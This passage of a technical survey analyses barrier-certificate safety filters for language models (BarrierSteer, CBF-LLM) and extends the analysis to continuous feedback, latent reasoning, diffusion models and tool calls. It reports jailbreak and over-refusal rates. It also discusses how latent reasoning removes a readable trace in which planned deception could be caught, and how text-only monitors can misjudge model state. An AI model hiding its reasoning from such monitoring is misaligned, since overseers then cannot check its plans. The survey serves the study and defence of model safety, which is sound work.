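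The consensus theorems also give a reason to control the first row. With a causal mask, the first row's motion determines where the other rows end up. When the value matrices are the identity, the first row stays fixed and the others converge to its position from almost every starting state. A controller that moves the first row would therefore have a strong effect in a very deep network. But an ordinary forward pass goes through the layers only once, and after one pass the rows in the GPT-2 XL example still decoded to many different words. A safety filter has to work within that single pass, and theorems on infinite depth prove little about it.

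*Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026) shows that a model with separate layers has the same kinds of equilibria as the continuous one, with matching stability. For a version with uniform attention and a symmetric value matrix, the proof requires the step size times the largest absolute eigenvalue of that matrix to be below one half. Altafini also ran the model with the trained weights of ALBERT, a language model whose layers all share the same weights, and found that it converged to the predicted direction. The test omitted the feed-forward networks and simplified the normalization.

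This is better evidence for the overall behavior of attention than for a safety margin, which depends on the exact position of one row after a few dozen layers. Other control results have the same limitation. For example, *Mean-field Token Steering* (2026) finds the least-effort way to steer a whole distribution of token vectors through continuous depth, but leaves discrete layers and finite numbers of tokens to later work.

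The flow and jump conditions of a barrier certificate are separate inequalities, so a proof about the pass remains useful if someone later proves the jump condition. For the Barrier Lyapunov filter, combining the two proofs would require the pass to end with enough clearance to exclude every bad token, and the next embedding to start with enough clearance for the floor to hold again. A designer can check the second requirement on real embeddings without using the differential equation. If common, harmless tokens often fail it, the score needs to change before a better theorem about the pass would help.

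## Barrier methods that steer from one token to the next

The filters for a single forward pass leave out the choice of token. Two other methods, BarrierSteer and CBF-LLM, apply a barrier condition once per generated token. BarrierSteer corrects a hidden state before the decoder picks the next token, which requires predicting the jump. CBF-LLM avoids this prediction by scoring the text that each candidate token would produce.

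### How BarrierSteer corrects a hidden state

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train small neural networks to distinguish safe hidden states from unsafe ones, and use a network's output $b(h)$ as a barrier function. For training data, they record the hidden state of each response token at layer 20 and label it by whether a separate classifier rated the whole response harmful or harmless. In their main experiment, 320 kinds of harmful request yield about 2.75 million labeled states per model.

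During generation, let $h_t$ be the layer-20 state in the current pass and $h_{t-1}$ the one in the previous pass. If $b(h_t) \ge 0$, BarrierSteer changes nothing. Otherwise it treats the difference $h_t - h_{t-1}$ as a velocity and looks for the closest velocity $u$ that satisfies a barrier condition:

$$\min_u \lVert u - (h_t - h_{t-1})\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \nabla b(h_t), u\rangle + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0.$$

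The constant $\alpha > 0$ is the steering strength. With the solution $u^*$, BarrierSteer replaces $h_t$ by $h'_t = h_{t-1} + u^*$, and the remaining layers continue from there. For a single barrier this amounts to

$$h'_t = h_t + \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ -\alpha\, b(h_t) - \langle \nabla b(h_t),\, h_t - h_{t-1}\rangle\bigr)}{\lVert \nabla b(h_t)\rVert^2}\ \nabla b(h_t),$$

so the correction points in the direction in which $b$ rises fastest. If the gradient is zero at an unsafe state, no $u$ satisfies the constraint.

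The default version merges $K$ barriers $b_1, \dots, b_K$ into one smooth function:

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}.$$

$B$ never exceeds the lowest $b_k$, so $B \ge 0$ implies that every barrier is nonnegative. The gap between $B$ and the lowest $b_k$ is at most $(\ln K)/\kappa$. In the main experiment, with four barriers and $\kappa = 100$, that gap is at most 0.014.

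### A velocity measured across a token jump

In the hybrid model, $h_{t-1}$ and $h_t$ belong to different passes. To get from one to the other, the transformer runs the layers above 20 in the earlier pass, chooses a token, embeds it, and runs the first 20 layers of the new pass. The difference $h_t - h_{t-1}$ is therefore the net effect of a jump and two stretches of flow. It is not a velocity in the sense of the flow condition, and shrinking the time step in the formula would not make it one, because no hidden states exist between two tokens.

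Tran and colleagues model the motion as $\dot h = u$, as if the controller could set the velocity freely. The controller can write any vector into layer 20 at the current step, but it cannot directly set the state there at the next step. A correction at the output of layer 20 changes only the activations in the layers above it, including their cached keys and values, so the corrected vector never reaches the first 20 layers of the next pass. For a given prompt, $h_{t+1}$ therefore depends only on the tokens generated so far, and the correction can affect $b(h_{t+1})$ only by changing which token the decoder picks.

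### What the quadratic program ensures

Suppose first that the barrier is linear, $b(h) = \langle w, h\rangle + c$. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the constraint gives

$$b(h'_t) = b(h_{t-1}) + \langle w, u^*\rangle \ \ge\ b(h_{t-1}) - \alpha\, b(h_t).$$

When $h_t$ is unsafe, $-\alpha\, b(h_t)$ is positive. If the previous state was safe, the corrected state is therefore also safe, with a slightly higher score than the previous state. This holds for any positive $\alpha$, since most of the correction undoes the fall from $b(h_{t-1})$ to $b(h_t)$.

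If the previous state was also unsafe, the inequality guarantees much less. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a score of −1 in both passes, the correction raises the score only to −0.99. If the score rises from −2 to −1 without correction, the inequality already holds, so the program leaves the state at −1.

The two-token example shows both cases. The controller reads and corrects $x$ halfway through each pass, with $b(x) = x + 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. The midpoint is 1.213 after token A and −1.213 after token B, which is unsafe. For the prompt AB, the program starts from A's midpoint and moves the state to 1.215. The pass ends at 0.737 and greedy decoding picks A, so the correction works. For the prompt BB, the program moves the state from −1.213 to −1.211. The pass ends at −0.734, still well inside B's token cell, and the output is BBBB.

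What happens next depends on which state the controller stores as $h_{t-1}$. If it stores the corrected state, the corrections add up, and the 1,112th produces an A, or the twelfth if $\alpha = 1$. If it stores the state as the model computed it, which is how the published pseudocode reads, each correction starts over and B repeats forever. The pseudocode also computes its first two states from the same prompt, so taken literally, it would make the prompt AB behave like BB.

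For a curved barrier, the gradient at $h_t$ may differ from the gradient at $h_{t-1}$ or $h'_t$. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved, Taylor's theorem gives

$$b(h'_t) \ \ge\ b(h_{t-1}) - \alpha\, b(h_t) - \frac{M}{2}\Bigl(\lVert h'_t - h_t\rVert^2 + \lVert h_{t-1} - h_t\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

The last term can outweigh the others because the state can change a lot from one token to the next. Suppose $b(x) = 1 - x^2$, which makes the range from −1 to 1 safe, and the state goes from −0.5 to 2 with $\alpha = 1$. The program gives $u = -0.75$, so the corrected state is −1.25, which overshoots the safe range even though the previous state was safe.

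The theorem in the paper concerns a different step from the one the algorithm takes. Its proof starts at $h_t$, follows the velocity $u^*$ for one unit of time and concludes that $B(h'_t) \ge e^{-\alpha} B(h_t)$, whereas the algorithm starts at $h_{t-1}$. The theorem's result for safe states is irrelevant to the algorithm, which leaves those states unchanged. For unsafe states, the theorem guarantees that the violation shrinks to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its size, a reduction of about 1% at $\alpha = 0.01$. The rise from −2 to −1 is a counterexample for the algorithm, because the violation there does not shrink at all. The theorem also assumes that the finite-difference model describes the motion well near $h_t$, without bounding the error.

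Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected state may not be safe after one step and that they have no worst-case guarantee for the text. Even in the linear case, the inequality applies only to the vector at layer 20. The decoder may still pick a token that makes $b(h_{t+1})$ negative, and the method corrects the new state only after that token is in the text.

### Results on four models

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The test used adversarial prompts for 80 harmful behaviors that were absent from the training data, though the prompting methods were the same. A further test used adaptive prompts, optimized against the defended model. The main comparison is with SaP, an earlier method that learns linear constraints on hidden states and enforces them by gradient descent at each token. The table gives percentages, and the "harmful"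 columns show the share of prompts that led to a harmful response:

| Model | Harmful: undefended / SaP / BarrierSteer | Harmful, adaptive prompts: undefended / BarrierSteer | Harmless prompts refused: undefended / BarrierSteer | Math problems solved: undefended / BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 70 / 53 | 28.0 / 32.0 | 74.2 / 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8 | 74 / 19.6 | 20.4 / 21.0 | 64.2 / 62.6 |
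| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 72 / 1.6 | 41.6 / 43.4 | 20.9 / 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7 | 62 / 24.8 | 27.6 / 29.4 | 24.9 / 13.0 |

On the standard prompts, BarrierSteer had the lowest harmful rate of the tested defenses on every model. A control experiment on Gemma suggests that the form of the correction matters. The harmful rate was 18.2% when the same barrier only triggered the addition of a fixed vector, and 12.5% when it triggered the removal of a fixed direction.

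The adaptive results are less consistent. Gemma's 53% has a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs. Always removing a fixed direction did better, at 32%, but cut Gemma's math score to 49.5%. On Llama-2, a safety reminder in the prompt did almost as well as BarrierSteer (2% against 1.6%) but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 68%.

The paper's claim that BarrierSteer preserves utility holds for general knowledge, where scores fell by less than two points on every model, but not for math on Qwen2, where the score fell by almost half. Steering may not be the cause, because SaP and both fixed-vector methods also scored between 12.4% and 13.1% on that test, and BarrierSteer still scored 13.0% with a tenth of the steering strength. A difference in how the test was run could also explain these scores.

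The paper's text gives $\alpha = 0.01$ for the main results, but its sweep over steering strengths shows that the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama-2 are those for $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.01, the adaptive harmful rate was 73% on Gemma, slightly higher than without the defense, and 61% on Ministral. At 0.1, Qwen2 refused 60% of harmless prompts. No single setting worked well on all four models, and the useful range can be narrow. On Ministral, doubling $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raised refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 68% and cut the math score from 63% to 10%.

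Very weak steering was often enough on the standard prompts. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the harmful rate was 0.2% on Qwen2, 0.9% on Llama-2 and 3.1% on Gemma. This fits the linear calculation, in which a safe previous state makes the correction large whatever $\alpha$ is. But on Ministral the rate was 18%, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

BarrierSteer is fast because it computes the correction from a formula. On Qwen2, correcting a token took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP. The difference is smaller for whole responses because those times include running the model. Generating the responses to one set of prompts took 35.3 seconds without a defense, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

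### Merging fourteen barriers

In a separate experiment on Qwen2, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. The undefended model gave harmful responses to 22.8% of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.9%. They present this as evidence that separately trained barriers combine well.

The merged result depends heavily on $\kappa$, which was 0.01 here. With $K = 14$ barriers, $(\ln K)/\kappa$ is 264, so if all the scores are equal, each must reach 264 before $B$ is nonnegative. The training loss does not reward scores above zero, so the merged barrier indicates a large violation almost everywhere. This has much the same effect as a very high steering strength.

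At $\kappa = 50$, where $B$ is close to the lowest score, the harmful rate was 7.6%, worse than the average for a single barrier. Solving the quadratic program with all 14 constraints gave 1.8% without such an offset, so combining barriers does help. But the paper reports only harmful rates for this experiment, not refusals or utility. On Gemma, with four barriers and $\alpha = 0.2$, lowering $\kappa$ from 100 to 1 cut the general-knowledge score from 71% to 44%, so similar damage may explain part of the merged filter's low harmful rate on Qwen2.

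### Scoring the text after each candidate token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, apply the barrier to the text itself. Let $v(s)$ be a score for the string $s$, positive for desirable text and negative for undesirable text. Before the decoder picks a token, the filter computes $v(s \circ w)$ for candidate tokens $w$ and admits only those with

$$v(s \circ w) \ \ge\ \gamma\, v(s), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

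The 2024 paper writes $1 - \alpha$ for $\gamma$. (One of its formulas has the inequality reversed, but its algorithm has it right.) This is Prajna and Jadbabaie's convex transition condition with $\sigma = \gamma$, applied to strings. If the prompt has a nonnegative score and every chosen token passes, then after $n$ tokens

$$v(s_n) \ \ge\ \gamma^n\, v(s_0) \ \ge\ 0.$$

The proof needs no assumption about hidden states, smoothness or the decoding rule, because the filter evaluates the score after the jump.

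With $\gamma = 0$, the filter only forbids negative scores. The 2024 paper calls this case a blacklist. The 2025 paper uses that name for $\gamma = 1$, which contradicts its own formula, because at $\gamma = 1$ the score may never fall. Values in between limit how fast the score can fall, but they don't preserve a margin for long. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the guaranteed floor after 30 tokens is 0.12% of the starting score. If the text starts out undesirable, lower values of $\gamma$ are stricter. Setting $\gamma = 0$ then requires a nonnegative score immediately, while $\gamma = 1$ only prevents the score from getting worse.

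The filter masks the rejected tokens and rescales the other probabilities. Miyaoka and Inoue prove in their 2025 paper that, among all distributions that avoid the rejected tokens, the resulting distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own. If the admitted tokens had a total probability of $Z$ before filtering, the divergence is $-\ln Z$, which grows without limit as $Z$ approaches zero.

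Neither paper has a rule for that state. The algorithm checks tokens from most to least probable until $K$ have passed. If fewer than $K$ tokens in the vocabulary pass, the loop runs past the end of the list. If none passes, the rescaling divides by zero. A decoder can identify dead ends in advance with an automaton, but not with a learned score. A designer has to add a fallback, such as ending the text or backing up to an earlier token. Falling back on the unfiltered model would void the guarantee.

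### Experiments on positive text

Both papers used Llama 3 8B with $K = 30$ and generated up to 30 new tokens. They scored text with a sentiment classifier, subtracting the larger of its "negative" and "neutral" scores from its "positive" score. The goal was positive text, so the experiments do not test the filter on harmful content.

The 2024 experiment generated 100 continuations of one prompt. The blacklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per continuation, while the filter rejected 138 at $\gamma = 0.2$ and 162 at $\gamma = 0.7$. A stricter rule can reject fewer tokens in total because it keeps the text away from the boundary, where many candidate tokens fail.

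The 2025 experiment used 50 openings of Reddit posts, chosen because the unfiltered model continued them in a non-positive way. A language model rated the results for naturalness and positivity:

| Filter | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positivity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| $\gamma = 0$ | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| $\gamma = 0.2$ | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
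| $\gamma = 0.4$ | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| $\gamma = 0.6$ | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| $\gamma = 0.8$ | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The number of rejected tokens shows no clear trend here below $\gamma = 1$, so the drop in rejections in the 2024 experiment may have been specific to its prompt. Positivity also hardly changes between $\gamma = 0$ and 0.8. At $\gamma = 1$, the filter rejected about 350 tokens for each one it added, and one text ended in a string of hashtags.

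A test after every token also rejects sentences that start badly and end well, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" The 2025 paper therefore adds a version that samples blocks of three tokens and tests the score only at the end of each block. This version samples until $K$ blocks have passed the test, so it may never finish if acceptable blocks are very rare. The guarantee holds only at every third token, so someone reading the text as it appears can still see an undesirable prefix.

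With two candidate blocks, the block filter produced no non-positive texts, whereas picking the higher-scoring of two unfiltered blocks left 30% of texts non-positive. With five candidates, neither method produced any. The block filter's texts also had higher naturalness ratings, 0.72 against 0.59 with two candidates. Part of that advantage may arise because the algorithm samples blocks according to the model's probabilities and then uses the same probabilities to choose among them. With many candidates, this squares the probabilities, which is like halving the temperature.

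*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* uses an even longer step, a whole turn of conversation. It learns a neural barrier function over these turns and uses it to filter harmful queries. A condition between turns can account for gradual drift over a conversation, but it does not constrain the individual tokens of a reply.

### What each method guarantees and costs

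Silvestre and colleagues set their first-token control apart from barrier filters that act after the model. CBF-LLM is such a filter, while BarrierSteer acts inside the model, as theirs does. The methods differ mainly in whether they know the chosen token:

| | BarrierSteer | CBF-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter scores | Layer-20 state before the next token | Each candidate text after the next token |
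| Guarantee if the score is right | Corrected state is safe, if the barrier is linear and the previous state was safe | Every prefix is acceptable, if the prompt is and a token always passes |
| Next state after sampling | No bound | Nonnegative score |
| Access required | Hidden states | Token probabilities |
| Measured slowdown | 12% on Qwen2-1.5B | 18 to 24% on Llama 3 8B for $\gamma \le 0.8$ |

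The slowdowns were measured on different models and hardware, so they do not show which method is faster. CBF-LLM's classifier has to score at least 30 candidates per token, so a large classifier would slow generation much more than the small sentiment model did. BarrierSteer evaluates its barriers once per token, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

A decoder can also use BarrierSteer's barrier the way CBF-LLM uses its score. Since the layer-20 state depends only on the string, the decoder can append each candidate token, run the first 20 layers and test whether $b$ is nonnegative. This would require part of a forward pass per candidate, though the software can process candidates together. The finite-difference model would be replaced by an exact test of the state after the jump, which would remove the error term for curved barriers.

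### When the learned score is wrong

Both guarantees depend on the accuracy of the learned score. Either token-level method could add a margin for errors, as *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* does, but the published experiments use a threshold of zero. Bounding the error is harder, because the bound must hold for every text or state the system can reach, whereas a classifier's test accuracy is an average over examples.

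A filter can also make rare errors more common in its output. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the model's probability lies on bad tokens, and the classifier wrongly admits a share $f$ of it while admitting all good tokens. After rescaling, the probability of a bad token is

$$\frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)}.$$

The filter becomes less reliable as the model puts more probability on bad tokens. If the filter misses a fraction $f = 2\%$ of that probability, the chance of sampling a bad token after filtering is 0.2% when bad tokens had 10% of the probability, 15% when they had 90%, and 66% when they had 99%.

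In one example from the 2024 paper, the blacklist filter made this kind of error by admitting a continuation with the words "your work is too tiny", although the paper counts all the filtered texts as positive. Miyaoka and Inoue point out that some errors probably arise because the classifier learned from complete texts but the filter applies it to fragments.

BarrierSteer's training gives each state the label of the finished response, so the barrier learns to predict how unfinished text will end. But its loss function penalizes negative scores on safe states and scores above a small negative margin on unsafe states. If both penalties have equal weight, even a perfectly trained single barrier gives a nonnegative score to any state that is more likely than not to end in a harmless response. A state with a 40% chance of a harmful ending would count as safe. A barrier that estimated this probability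 directly would be closer to the risk function $R$ that bounds the chance of unsafe text.

Correcting the states adds another source of error. The networks are trained on states from real text, but the correction moves a state along the network's own gradient to a point that may not correspond to any text. The score there can rise without a corresponding change in what the model writes next. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that later layers and decoding can still turn an apparently safe state into unsafe text.

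The measured rates of harmful responses are better evidence than the score because they come from the finished responses. However, the same classifier labeled both the training and test responses. If it misses some kind of harm, the barrier is not trained to avoid that harm and the test does not count it.

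## Systems whose jumps differ: continuous feedback, diffusion and tool calls

In the standard decoding model, every pass ends with a token choice, and the next pass starts from that token's embedding. Some newer systems postpone the choice or remove it from the feedback loop. In systems that call tools, part of the context comes from outside the model.

### Feeding back an average of embeddings

Farid mentions a deterministic version of generation, in which the model receives the expected embedding of its next token instead of the embedding of one chosen token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studies this map with a fixed prompt followed by a single vector $x$. If $p_w(x)$ is the probability of token $w$ and $e_w$ is its embedding, the next vector is

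$$x^{+} = F(x) = \sum_w p_w(x)\, e_w.$$

The new vector replaces the old one at the same position, so the context does not grow and the state is just that vector. A jump still follows every pass, but its outcome now depends smoothly on the state (except in mixture-of-experts models, where the router can switch experts). The gradient of a safety function therefore predicts the function's value in the next pass too.

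$F(x)$ is an average of token embeddings, so it always lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The hull is therefore forward-invariant, but this doesn't rule out any text because the hull contains every token's embedding.

The two-token example shows what smooth feedback changes. Let token A lead by a logit gap of $100\,(x(1) - 0.7)$, as in the earlier sampling example, and start each pass from the average $2p_A - 2p_B$:

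| Pass | Start at $T = 0.5$ | Start at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 1.891 |
| 3 | 1.996 | −0.424 |
| 4 | 1.996 | −2.000 |

At the lower temperature, two evaluations are enough to certify safety. The next start increases with the current one, and starts of 1.99 and 2 lead to 1.9935 and 1.9969, so any pass that starts between 1.99 and 2 leads to another that starts in the same range. A run that enters this range therefore stays safe forever. Sampling at the same temperature instead would eventually pick B.

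At $T = 1$, the run leaves the safe set by the fourth pass. Greedy decoding would keep it safe, because the jump to A erases small errors that smooth feedback carries into the next pass.

### Contraction and chaos in real models

The simplest smooth argument over many passes is contraction: if every pass brings any two states closer together, all runs converge to one fixed point. For models that use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, Jones writes the derivative of the loop as

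$$DF = \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\, J,$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the normalized final hidden state with respect to $x$, and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token distribution. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so the loop contracts whenever

$$T > \tfrac14\, d^2 \Lambda,$$

where $d$ is the largest distance between two embeddings and $\Lambda$ is the largest norm of $J$ on the hull. For Qwen2.5-0.5B this threshold is at least 2,700, a temperature at which the choice of token would be almost uniformly random. Low temperatures give no general guarantee either. The derivative vanishes where one token clearly leads, but near a tie it grows like $1/T$.

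Between these extremes, Jones found both repeating loops and chaos, in which nearby states drift apart and no period appears. Without steering, eleven of fourteen dense models were chaotic at some temperatures. In one closely studied range of temperatures and steering strengths for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the settings passed a short test for chaos. In a random sample of those settings, 74% were still chaotic after 100,000 steps.

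A chaotic system can still have a safety certificate, because a set can be forward invariant even when the states inside it diverge from each other. But chaos makes error bounds much harder to use. Multiplying together the largest possible stretch of each step overstated the measured growth in chaotic runs by a factor of about 15 per step. Bounding eight steps together reduced this factor to about 1.4. A useful smooth argument therefore has to bound several passes as one map.

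Jones also proved results about the full transformer map with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges guaranteed to contain the exact values. At one setting of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the loop has two attracting cycles. The most probable tokens repeat "is it" in one cycle and a blank line and "The existence" in the other. The proof covers all 24 layers and infinitely many passes. However, it shows convergence to the "is it" cycle only within a region of radius $2^{-681}$, or about $10^{-205}$. This is far smaller than the spacing of numbers in ordinary computer arithmetic, and the proof does not establish which cycle the loop reaches from its usual starting vector.

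The two cycles show that convergence does not imply good text. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) links a contracting feedback loop to repetition in continuous diffusion models, so proving contraction in such a model could mean certifying repetitive text.

The printed tokens also don't always reveal the state. In 65 of the 182 chaotic runs that Jones found along one line of settings, the most probable tokens repeated exactly for 2,000 steps while the vector never settled into a cycle. A monitor that reads only this text would wrongly report a stable loop.

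Jones also tested Soft Thinking, a reasoning method that feeds back such averages while its context grows. Its published version averages only the most probable tokens, so the feedback can jump when a token enters or leaves that set. Changing only how the software grouped requests altered 14.5%, 28.9% and 19.5% of three reasoning models' answers to school math problems, compared with 10.2%, 21.5% and 19.9% with ordinary sampled reasoning. Nearly all the changes occurred on problems where a run reached its length limit, so the experiment gives little evidence that vector feedback is less reliable when the reasoning finishes.

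### Reasoning without intermediate tokens

Coconut, introduced by Hao and colleagues in 2024, feeds back the final hidden state itself. During training, these vectors gradually replace written reasoning steps. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form for Coconut and its successor CODI, which learns from written reasoning by self-distillation:

$$h_t = M(s, v_1, \dots, v_t), \qquad v_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

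Here $s$ is the prompt, $M$ is a full pass that returns the last row, and $g$ is either the identity or a learned map. After $K$ such steps the model goes back to choosing tokens and writes its answer. During reasoning, the state is the prompt and all the vectors so far, or their cached keys and values.

The $K$ passes form one smooth map from the prompt's embeddings to the first answer token's logits. One Lipschitz bound can cover all $K$ passes because no token is chosen between them. The bound may grow quickly with $K$ if later passes can amplify errors, and it still has to be small enough to keep the logits inside the first answer token's cell.

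For a known prompt, a certificate may not need such a bound. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the vectors as a deterministic function of what precedes them. If $K$ is fixed and the arithmetic is exact, the prompt determines every vector, and the prompt and the answer so far determine the next token's probabilities, so the reduction to strings applies again. A search like BEAVER could compute bounds on the answer without first sampling chains of reasoning, a step Wadhwa and colleagues needed for models that reason in text. The search would still have to deal with the many possible wordings of a safe answer.

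Such a search cannot judge the reasoning, because the vectors have no inherent meaning as text. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) names the lack of a readable reasoning trace as a safety concern. Written reasoning is an imperfect record, but an oracle can at least reject a plan that appears in it. With latent reasoning, checking a property such as "the model never considers deceiving the user" would require a classifier of vectors, which would have all the problems of a learned safety score.

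Some newer methods keep part of the reasoning as text. According to *Thinking Without Words* (2026), HybridCoT interleaves latent vectors with text tokens to remain partly interpretable. The same paper argues that discrete tokens can also achieve the efficiency gains of latent reasoning. A decoder could then mask reasoning steps again, though a person may not be able to read tokens that stand for abstract steps.

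*Thinking in Flow* adds a continuous "thought state" that runs alongside ordinary decoding, follows a differential equation and persists from token to token. The paper proves that this state is stable and that its corrections to the transformer stay bounded however long the text becomes. This continuous-time argument holds across token jumps because the jumps do not reset the thought state. A bounded correction can still change a token when the logit gap is small, and the evidence that answers become more robust is experimental.

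### Denoising a whole text before choosing tokens

A flow language model generates all positions of a text together. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Map Language Models*, represent each token by a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, which is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Generation starts from Gaussian noise and follows the differential equation

$$\dot x = \frac{D_t(x) - x}{1 - t}, \qquad 0 \le t < 1.$$

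The network's output $D_t(x)$ estimates the probability of each possible final token at every position, given the noisy state. The equation moves each position toward these probabilities. At the end, the decoder picks the token with the largest entry at each position.

The state is the pair $(x, t)$, and the only token jump comes at the end. No later computation uses the chosen tokens, so the proof only needs to show that the final state lies in the cell of an acceptable text. It does not need a set of strings that is closed under decoding.

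The difficulty moves to the starting state, which is a vector of Gaussian noise. Each noise vector leads to one text, so the probability of an unsafe text is the probability of drawing a vector from the set that leads to unsafe texts. If that probability is positive, no worst-case certificate can cover every starting vector. A probabilistic certificate would have to bound the probability of this set, which, with GPT-2's vocabulary and 1,024 positions, lies in a space of more than 51 million dimensions.

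The factor $1/(1-t)$ is also a problem because it grows without limit just before the token choice. Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between generated and real data, but at a time slightly before the end, and the constant in the bound depends on how early one stops. They also train a network to cover the whole flow in a single step, which leaves no intermediate states for a flow condition to apply to.

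### A continuous stage followed by a discrete one

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Stochastic Localization for Non-autoregressive Generation*, combine continuous denoising with masked diffusion, which starts from blank positions and gradually fills them with tokens. They give every token an embedding $e_w$ of length 1 and represent a noisy token as

$$z = \gamma\, e_w + \sqrt{\gamma}\;\epsilon,$$

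where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\gamma$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. At $\gamma = 0$ the vector is zero and serves as the blank. As $\gamma$ grows, $z$ identifies the token more and more clearly.

The fixed length lets one network handle both stages. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token given $z$ is proportional to its prior probability times

$$\exp\!\left(\langle e_w, z\rangle - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert e_w\rVert^2\right).$$

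The last term is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The ideal prediction then depends only on $z$, and the network does not need the noise level as an input.

The sampler first runs a number of continuous steps, in which every position holds partial evidence for several tokens. It then switches to masked diffusion, which turns the remaining uncertainty into tokens. Wu and colleagues tested six ways of dividing the steps. They scored the texts with MAUVE, a measure of how closely the distribution of generated texts matches that of human texts, with 1 as the best score:

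| Continuous steps | Discrete steps | Total | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 32 | 0.501 |
| 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.662 |
| 32 | 16 | 48 | 0.587 |
| 16 | 48 | 64 | 0.702 |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 0.589 |
| 32 | 48 | 80 | 0.724 |

For a given total number of steps, the split with more discrete steps scored higher. The comparison is imperfect because Wu and colleagues tuned the switching point for each row and used different values for 16 and 32 continuous steps. Still, the sampler is efficient. With the same network, plain masked diffusion scored only 0.495 with 1,024 steps, and the best version that could also erase and replace tokens scored 0.722.

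These scores measure text quality, not safety. A sampler that matches human writing closely would also match the share of it that is harmful.

The continuous stage helps with a certificate because, for a single position considered alone, the ideal prediction of the embedding never changes by more than $z$ does. For a whole text, the prediction can change by as much as the change in $z$ times the number of positions, because evidence about one token can change the predictions for all the others. The trained network only approximates the ideal prediction, so a proof would need a separate bound for the network.

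The discrete stage requires a stronger jump condition than ordinary decoding if it fills several positions at once. Lee and colleagues give the example of a data set that contains only "new york" and "san diego". A sampler that picks both words independently in one step also produces "new diego" and "san york". If the two real names are equally common, half the output is wrong. A certificate therefore has to check every combination of tokens that one step can produce, even when each token is acceptable by itself.

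The sampler in *Masked Language Flow Models* (Azangulov, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, 2026) jumps when its state reaches a threshold, as the thermostat does. It denoises the open positions continuously and fixes a token as soon as its probability reaches $1 - \varepsilon$. It replaces the noisy vector with the token's clean embedding, which then serves as context for the remaining positions. Each jump fixes at least one token, so generating a text of $n$ tokens takes at most $n$ jumps.

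The threshold makes these jumps easier to bound. If the probabilities are exact, fixing a token early changes the distribution of the final text by at most $\varepsilon$. If the probability of unsafe text is at most $\delta$ without early fixing, it is at most $\delta + n\varepsilon$ when $n$ tokens are fixed early. To guarantee an added risk below 1% for 1,024 tokens, $\varepsilon$ must be at most about 0.00001. This calculation leaves out the extra guidance that Azangulov and colleagues apply during sampling. They tested their models on math problems and instruction following, not on safety.

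### Tool calls as mode switches

Pakniyat models a language model that uses tools as a system with two modes. In the generation mode $q_G$ it produces tokens as usual. When it emits an action token, such as the start of a search request, the context reaches what control theorists call a switching manifold, a set of states that triggers a change of mode. The system enters the execution mode $q_E$, and generation stops while the tool runs. When the tool returns an output $y$, the context jumps to

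$$s^{+} = \Pi\bigl(\Phi(s, \mathrm{enc}(y))\bigr),$$

and generation resumes. Here $\mathrm{enc}$ converts the output into tokens, $\Phi$ inserts them into the context, and $\Pi$ trims the result to fit the window.

A certificate has to include the state of the outside world, because a tool can delete a file or move a robot arm before it returns any text, and it has to include the mode as well. When the decoder picks an action token, the requested action must be safe to start from the current state of the world. A decoder can enforce this by masking the action token or by checking the complete request before it runs. During execution, the context stays fixed while the world changes. If the tool controls a physical machine, an ordinary flow condition applies, with a real differential equation instead of an idealized one.

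The return to generation needs another condition. If $b$ is again the safety function at the start of a pass, and $Y$ is the set of outputs that the tool may return, then

$$b\bigl(\Pi(\Phi(s, \mathrm{enc}(y)))\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y \in Y.$$

A tool's output is what control theory calls a disturbance, an input the controller does not choose. The model assigns no reliable probability to it, and a mask on the model's own tokens does not restrict it. In the two-token example, a tool can start the next pass from −2 by writing B, even if the decoder avoids B.

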